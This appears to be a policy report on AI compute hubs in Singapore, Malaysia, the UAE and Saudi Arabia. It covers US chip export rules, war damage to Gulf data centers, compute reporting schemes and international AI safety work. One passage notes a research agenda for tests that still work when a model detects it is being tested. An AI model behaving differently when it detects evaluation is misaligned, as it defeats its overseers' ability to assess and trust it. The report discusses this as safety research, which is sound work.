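Saudi Arabia also wants to attract foreign data by offering to keep it under foreign law. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until mid-May. A Saudi bill has no force until the cabinet approves it and the king issues it by royal decree.

The idea comes from data embassies. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government records in a data center there, with protections like those of an embassy, so that the Estonian state could go on working if someone attacked or occupied its territory. The Saudi draft extends this to commercial data and provides for three kinds of hub:

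| Kind of hub | Who uses it | Whose law governs the data | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data | That government's | An agreement between the two states |
| Extended | An operator that a foreign state supports | That foreign state's | An agreement between the states and one with the operator |
| Virtual | Customers of a provider in Saudi Arabia | That of a foreign state Saudi Arabia has designated | Saudi approval of the state and the provider |

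The virtual hub is the most novel. Suppose a German hospital group stores records with a provider in Riyadh, and Saudi Arabia has designated Germany. A German court could order the provider to hand over or delete records, and the Saudi authorities would help enforce the order. Without the law, the provider would answer to Saudi courts and might refuse a foreign court's order.

The draft would change less for the firm in the example than it seems to. If the firm moved from Johor to a virtual hub in Riyadh, with China as the designated state, Chinese courts could reach its training data there. China's data export rules would probably still apply, as would the US chip controls and the EU's duties on models sold in Germany. The draft concerns which courts can demand the data, while the US claim is based on the chips and the EU claim on sales in Germany.

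A customer would also have to trust Saudi Arabia to keep its word in a dispute, since the servers and staff are on Saudi territory. Ordinary embassies have the same weakness, but states have centuries of practice in respecting them and a strong interest in having their own respected. That incentive would be weaker for data embassies in Saudi Arabia, because few countries would host Saudi data in return. Estonia wanted a data embassy to keep its data safe from attack, which is also a weak argument for the Gulf in 2026.

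### War damage and the cost of building

Iran attacked Gulf states that host US forces after the American and Israeli strikes began. In March its drones and missiles damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, Just Security reported. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

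Cloud companies usually guard against failure by spreading a region's machines over several buildings some distance apart. That works well against a fire or power cut in one building, but an attacker with missiles can hit several in the same week.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked. The base's defenses give the campus some protection, but the base is also one of the most obvious targets in the country.

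Six people told Reuters that the UAE is now revising the plan. Four of them said the original 26-square-kilometer campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review. The first gigawatt is to stay at the original site with some added protection, so the most valuable part of the project will also be the easiest to find for several years.

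An analysis in Just Security estimates the war's effect on costs. Before the war, a 100 MW data center took about 22 months to connect in the UAE, against 24 in the United States. The analysis assumes a six-month delay, which would turn the UAE's two-month lead into a four-month lag. It also adds 10% to construction costs, excluding computers, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year. For the $30 billion Stargate UAE, that premium would be $150 million a year. With these changes, returns in the UAE fall below those in the United States.

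The estimate's assumptions could be wrong in either direction. State investors may accept lower returns for strategic reasons, and a lasting peace would reduce insurance costs. But the estimate leaves out the cost of losing the chips. At the roughly $3.45 million that Megaspeed recorded for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the 35,000 chips in a 100 MW hall would cost about $1.7 billion, and replacements would have to wait behind earlier orders.

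People may be harder to replace than machines. Foreign engineers can leave a country under missile attack more easily than local ones, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and Singapore.

Al-Eqtisadiah reports that state-backed companies nevertheless kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the war.

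### Whether business is moving from Southeast Asia

There is little sign yet of data center business moving from Malaysia to the Gulf, although Malaysian lenders have held up data center loans since the United States tightened its rules. In late November, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggested that Nvidia's troubles and uncertainty over US policy could give Gulf companies an edge. However, the rules offer less reason to move than the difference in status between Malaysia and the Gulf suggests.

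Chinese customers would gain almost nothing by moving from Johor to Abu Dhabi, because the limit on remote access applies worldwide. They would face the same threshold of 12 million TPP per data center, an operator with more reason to refuse them, and a UAE government that has agreed to cut AI ties with China. American cloud companies also have little reason to move, since they can keep adding chips in Malaysia without the new license.

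Customers that are neither Chinese nor American are the most likely to move to the Gulf. If an Indonesian bank wants to train a model while its Malaysian cloud operator is waiting for a license for the chips, Core42 can buy the same chips at once and rent them to the bank. The distance to Abu Dhabi would hardly matter for a training run.

Such a shift would take time to show. Even if construction took 22 months, as it did before the war, a 100 MW data center ordered when the November rule came out would not open before September 2028. Until then, the Gulf can take only as much business as its existing data centers can hold, and Stargate UAE's partners have their own plans for the first 200 MW. Any customer who signs before April 2027 also risks G42's right to buy chips without a license lapsing before the contract ends.

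## Whether hubs weaken or strengthen international AI governance

The four hubs differ in how Washington treats them, how close they are to China and who enforces the rules on chips.

| | Singapore | Malaysia | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US status | License for advanced chips since November 2026, except for US-owned firms | Same as Singapore | Group A:5; approved buyers need no license, G42 only until April 2027 | Group D:4; license required |
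| Chinese ties | Base for subsidiaries such as Alibaba's Apex | About half of data center capacity serves the Chinese market | G42 sold its Chinese holdings; a government platform has used Tencent Cloud | Huawei and Alibaba clouds; Humain has promised not to buy from Huawei |
| Own law on chips | None specific to AI chips | Permit to export US AI chips | General export controls | None specific to AI chips; data centers must register |
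| Main enforcement tool | Fraud and money laundering charges | Export permits and official advice | G42's own controls, with BIS oversight | US license conditions |
| Safety commitments | Bletchley Declaration; network of AI safety institutes | Voluntary national guidelines | Bletchley Declaration; G42's voluntary commitments | Bletchley Declaration |

The status the United States gives each hub follows alliances and investment more closely than local law. Malaysia has a rule written for American AI chips, yet BIS named it as a country with a higher risk of diversion. The UAE got the best terms after G42 cut its Chinese ties, the government promised investment and the country helped the United States in its war with Iran. Public authorities enforce the rules in Southeast Asia, while in the Gulf mostly US officials and the companies that hold the chips do so. Safety work seems not to have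 improved a hub's status. Singapore does far more of it than the other three, but its companies need licenses that G42 does not need until April.

International AI governance means the rules, standards and institutions through which countries jointly influence how companies build and use AI. Very little of it is binding. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed in November 2023, commits them only to cooperate on the risks of advanced models. US, Chinese and EU laws bind companies, but a single government or bloc wrote each of them.

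### Hiding, leniency and bargaining

In autumn 2024, the researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, that the more computing power is outside the United States, the less influence the country has over whether people use it responsibly. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* makes a similar argument about Southeast Asia, where uneven oversight of data centers lets outsiders choose the country with the least scrutiny. Its main evidence is a Chinese developer whose engineers flew hard drives to Malaysia. The case is good evidence of a gap in supervision but weaker evidence that the hub caused it, because US rules at the time also generally allowed the developer to rent computing power there.

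Hubs make it easier for a developer to split its computing across several jurisdictions. Suppose a Chinese-owned developer rents just under the US threshold from one operator in each of the four hubs and from another in Thailand. At 40% of peak speed, the five operators would together supply about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year. The developer could not use that total for one large training run, but each government could see only a fifth of it.

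There is less evidence that hubs compete by being lenient. The clearest example is Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign law govern some data in the kingdom. Munir Suboh, a lawyer in Riyadh, told Computer Weekly in May 2025 that the law would give Saudi Arabia an "unprecedented advantage" over countries that hesitate to give up sovereignty over foreign facilities. But the draft deals with courts and data, and would not loosen any AI safety rules. Computer Weekly also quoted a skeptic who expected developers to demand higher returns for the risk of building there.

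Business moves when one hub tightens its rules, as it did to Johor during Singapore's pause on new data centers. The pause had nothing to do with AI safety, but if Singapore alone imposed expensive safety checks, customers could again move to Johor.

The bargaining objection has the best evidence. Malaysia's unratified trade agreement paired tariff relief with alignment with US export controls. After the UAE's upgrade in July, Just Security found that the country appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The terms of the 2025 Gulf deals were also unclear, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that the administration might not have settled some crucial details.

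Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* recommended that Washington bargain harder by making chip access depend on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies, and on Gulf governments replacing Chinese cloud services with American ones. It noted that G42's former Chinese holdings had moved to another investment vehicle under the same Emirati national security adviser. It also reported that the venture arm of the state oil company Aramco had joined a $400 million investment round in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer.

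These demands concern ownership and suppliers. If Washington uses chip access to secure alignment against China, it has less left to offer in exchange for safety testing or incident reports. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, also warns that the hubs' own governments and companies could use the chips for surveillance or military AI, and that no international rules would stop them.

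### Cloud companies as regulators

Supporters of hubs argue that a few large operators are easier to supervise than thousands of chip buyers. The market is concentrated. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host the data centers needed for advanced AI development. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work.

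Proposals to use these companies as regulators predate the current disputes. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that companies supplying large amounts of compute should identify their customers and keep records, as banks do. They suggested that the scheme might also cover technology companies that train models on their own chips. Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), where cloud companies could secure the models and data on their machines, keep records, verify customers' identities and the kind of work those customers run, and enforce rules by cutting customers off.

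*Governing Through the Cloud* also describes how to calculate a customer's computing, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) turns that calculation into a reporting duty. Cloud companies would report each customer's total to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year, using this formula:

compute = peak speed × share of peak used × active seconds × number of chips.

If the customer in the example data center kept its 2,048 H100s busy for six months at 40% of peak, the report would show:

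989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 15.8 million × 2,048 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The operator would also compare its usage logs with the chip-hours it had billed, about 9 million in this case. To hide the work, the operator would have to falsify both its logs and its invoices.

Such reports would be more useful for checking a developer's claims afterward than for early warning. A 143-day training run could finish before the first report was due. The report would also combine everything the customer did, so an official couldn't distinguish one large run from hundreds of experiments. But the EU's AI Office could use the report to check a developer's claim that its model had stayed below 10²⁵ operations.

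*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that customers could spread their work across providers, and calls for a platform on which providers share information. Sharing information would be difficult in the hubs, where providers compete and operators with staff or records in China may need Beijing's approval to share data. Reporting to BIS would also be a problem for governments that don't want their companies to act as agents of a US regulator. Operators could instead report to their own governments, which would exchange totals with other governments, but no such arrangement exists among the four hubs.

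Another objection is that customer checks for cloud providers conflict with other rules, including privacy law. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites this finding by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. The conflict is more serious for checks on identity or content than for a count of chips and hours, which reveals little about what a customer computed. According to the paper, dangerous uses of a finished model would probably not require enough computing to stand out in a provider's records.

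Parts of the scheme already exist. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), Chinese buyers of chips such as the H200 must use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from logging in remotely. Under the November rule, data centers abroad are expected to check who owns their customers. Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025) reports that data center operators in Saudi Arabia must register with the communications regulator, and that Middle Eastern regulators may require security audits, disclosures of power use and minimum physical security. Officials could use the power disclosures to estimate roughly the maximum number of chips a site could be running, without seeing what its customers do.

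However, hardware can be hard to inspect even when it is concentrated. Megaspeed alone had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and after two years of investigation US officials had not publicly established whether any of its chips reached China.

G42 could become a harder case. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in May 2025 that more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers, and that more than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest AI training cluster. Lawfare reported that G42 would get 20% of the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary UAE deal. If those 100,000 chips were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e a year, and G42 would pass 400,000 H100e in about 19 months. Inspectors could easily find a company of that size, but G42's chairman is the UAE's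 national security adviser, so they would in effect be auditing the host government.

Washington could also supervise computing abroad through American data center operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, argues that Washington's possible authority over their American operators may be its strongest tool after export controls. That authority would remain even if foreign chips became good enough to replace American ones. According to the review, though, Washington would probably have to negotiate its claims with the host countries. The November rule gives American companies an advantage in Malaysia and Singapore, which may increase the number of data centers there that this authority could cover.

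### Whether hosting chips gives smaller states a voice

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines whether states can govern AI through the data centers on their territory. If they can, Malaysia gains a power that the more than 150 countries without such data centers lack. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the whole industry, but need enough capacity to keep a choice between the two.

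The hubs' record only partly supports this argument. Malaysia can restrict the export of American chips, but it does not know who rents them, and its ministers have mostly relayed Washington's rules. The UAE has gained real influence, and Just Security expects the July rule to give it more say over US AI policy, but the UAE has used its bargaining power mainly to get chips.

Singapore has the strongest voice of the four, and it comes mostly from sources other than its computing capacity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) attributes Singapore's role to its work on digital infrastructure, data governance, cybersecurity and AI standards. It describes Singapore's approach as "selective alignment", which means connecting regional and global networks without fully joining one side. Singapore would keep many of these strengths even if it hosted few AI chips. Johor's experience also suggests that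 large computing capacity alone does not give a government much influence over AI rules.

### A contest for advantage

China's government calls the November rule economic coercion, and some American descriptions of the policy suggest it is about competition. The Middle East Institute expects Gulf data centers to be a "force multiplier for US AI capacity" against China's own technology exports. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes data centers and chip access as tools of American power projection. BIS's announcement of the November rule cited national security and the global adoption of American technology but did not mention AI safety. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute Chinese companies can use for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

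On this view, officials should not call the controls governance, because the controls protect an American lead and impose few limits on American developers. A US lab may train a model in Virginia that is more dangerous than the one the controls stop a Chinese company from training in Johor.

One reply is that competition can produce useful safeguards. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the Gulf partnerships could let Washington build governance and technical safeguards into the infrastructure of future AI systems, though it does not treat success as certain. War on the Rocks also argues for tying capacity to safeguards, and warns that hubs could become conduits for adversaries if nobody enforces the safeguards. G42's customer screening and the checks that the November rule requires are some evidence that competition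 can produce safeguards. A future safety agreement would also need customer records and compute counts, whatever the original reason for collecting them.

A second reply is that self-interest does not disqualify a rule. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also suited the states that already had nuclear weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on that treaty, alongside an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

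The nuclear treaty includes promises by the states with weapons, other states chose to join it, and an international body inspects their sites. But the hubs did not consent to the November US rule, Washington promised them nothing in return, and BIS both administers the rule and judges who has broken it. The rule therefore governs the supply of chips, but it isn't international governance in the sense that a treaty would be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that treaty proposals for AI depend on reliable ways to measure computing inside a chip and prove how a company trained a model, and that the technology is not ready for that.

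### Duties about users and duties about models

The main binding rules on the hubs' data centers concern who gets the chips and where they go, not what a customer's model can do. Under the November rule, the kind of software matters only for the recommender system exemption. BIS's 2025 warning about weapons and military intelligence applied according to a model's purpose, but it covered only customers from certain countries.

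The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, since repealed, was the closest US chip rules came to controlling models. It limited where the weights could go but did not regulate what the models did. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that it applied to closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. The example data center would need almost four years to reach that figure.

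The EU AI Act requires providers of the largest models to test them and reduce their risks, regardless of where the models were trained. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute joined other developers in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies set risk limits for their own models. According to CSIS, the general AI guidelines of Singapore, Malaysia and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are also voluntary.

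If the firm in the example had a parent in Tokyo, sold only in Asia and trained a model that could help people make biological weapons, neither the US limit on remote access nor the EU's duties would apply. Malaysian law would not require the operator to ask about the model either. The strongest case for hubs assumes that operators could check large training runs for safety, but no hub currently requires them to.

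### Local law and unequal terms

US pressure has so far produced one binding rule specific to AI chips in the hubs, Malaysia's export permit. Singapore has relied on its existing laws. The other results are official advice and company promises, such as those of G42 and Humain, and company promises are easier to change than statutes.

This reluctance to legislate is partly reasonable. A hub that had copied the AI Diffusion Rule's limits into law would have had to repeal them or keep restrictions the United States had dropped. But without local laws, companies may stop complying if Washington changes its mind again or they no longer need American chips. A local law requiring operators to keep customer records would still apply in either case.

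RUSI warned that the Gulf deals might look like a double standard to European and Indo-Pacific allies, some of which had accepted American restrictions. The evidence of a double standard has since become stronger, because Malaysia adopted a permit for US chips and then lost license-free access to them, while the UAE gained it for G42 and other approved buyers.

All four hubs face the same limit on remote access, but the rules on who can buy new chips without a license are unequal. This inequality weakens the US claim that its terms reflect the risk of diversion, and gives other governments a reason to seek a political deal instead of improving their own controls. It has not yet visibly reduced compliance, since Malaysia and Singapore both told companies in November to take the US rules seriously.

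Washington could answer the complaint by publishing conditions that any hub could meet, such as customer records, inspections and penalties under local law for false statements. Singapore's talks on "trusted access" might produce such conditions. If Singapore accepted inspections and still needed the same licenses, other hubs would have little reason to do the same.

### The hubs in international safety work

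Singapore is the only one of the four in the international network of government AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, the UK, Japan and the EU. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), the network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

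Singapore co-leads the network's work on testing. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes a joint exercise that tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili, across five kinds of harm. The exercise was useful because developers often test their safeguards most thoroughly in English. The network's third exercise covered AI agents, and UK AISI's list of participants includes every current member except the United States.

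In May 2026, Singapore also announced a program to accredit independent AI testers, the first of its kind in Asia, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The program could make it practical for a government to have cloud operators require safety tests, because such a rule would need qualified testers.

The same month, Singapore hosted the meeting that produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and G42. Few other documents have contributors from both American labs and companies that the US government restricts.

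The Singapore Consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, control deployed systems and strengthen society's ability to withstand failures. It argues that companies and countries can often share safety research without losing much competitive advantage. Its agenda includes tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and secure access for outside evaluators. But its contributors describe it as "not a policy document", and it creates no duty for any company. It also acknowledges that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

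Gulf governments play a smaller role, and neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia belongs to the institute network. Researchers also pay uneven attention to the hubs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes Singapore and the UAE but not Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, although the Malaysian state of Johor already has more live data center capacity than Abu Dhabi.

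Southeast Asian governments are also under pressure to join competing groups. *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes Washington's Pax Silica, which aims to build an AI supply chain without China, and Beijing's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Neither is mainly a forum for joint safety testing, so a hub could join one without strengthening its supervision of AI. CSIS notes that ASEAN has not participated meaningfully as a bloc in wider international forums, which leaves each member to negotiate alone.

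The United States and China have also agreed to hold a direct dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, Axios reported in September 2026. The hubs have no formal part in this arrangement, even though an incident could involve a Chinese model running on American chips in Malaysia. In that case, the operator in Johor would probably hold some of the most useful records.

Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

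- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement mentions neither the hubs nor computing power. However, operators could help with disclosure and independent checks, because they can see when a customer starts using thousands of chips. If the compact set a threshold for large training runs, hub governments could require operators to tell a national institute when a customer reached it. The requirement would cover Chinese, American and local customers equally, unlike the November rule.

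Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs US and Chinese support. The hubs' route into the talks is also uncertain, because Saudi Arabia is the only G20 member among the four and the others would need invitations. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, and Malaysia and the two Gulf states could accept before anyone agrees on a compact.
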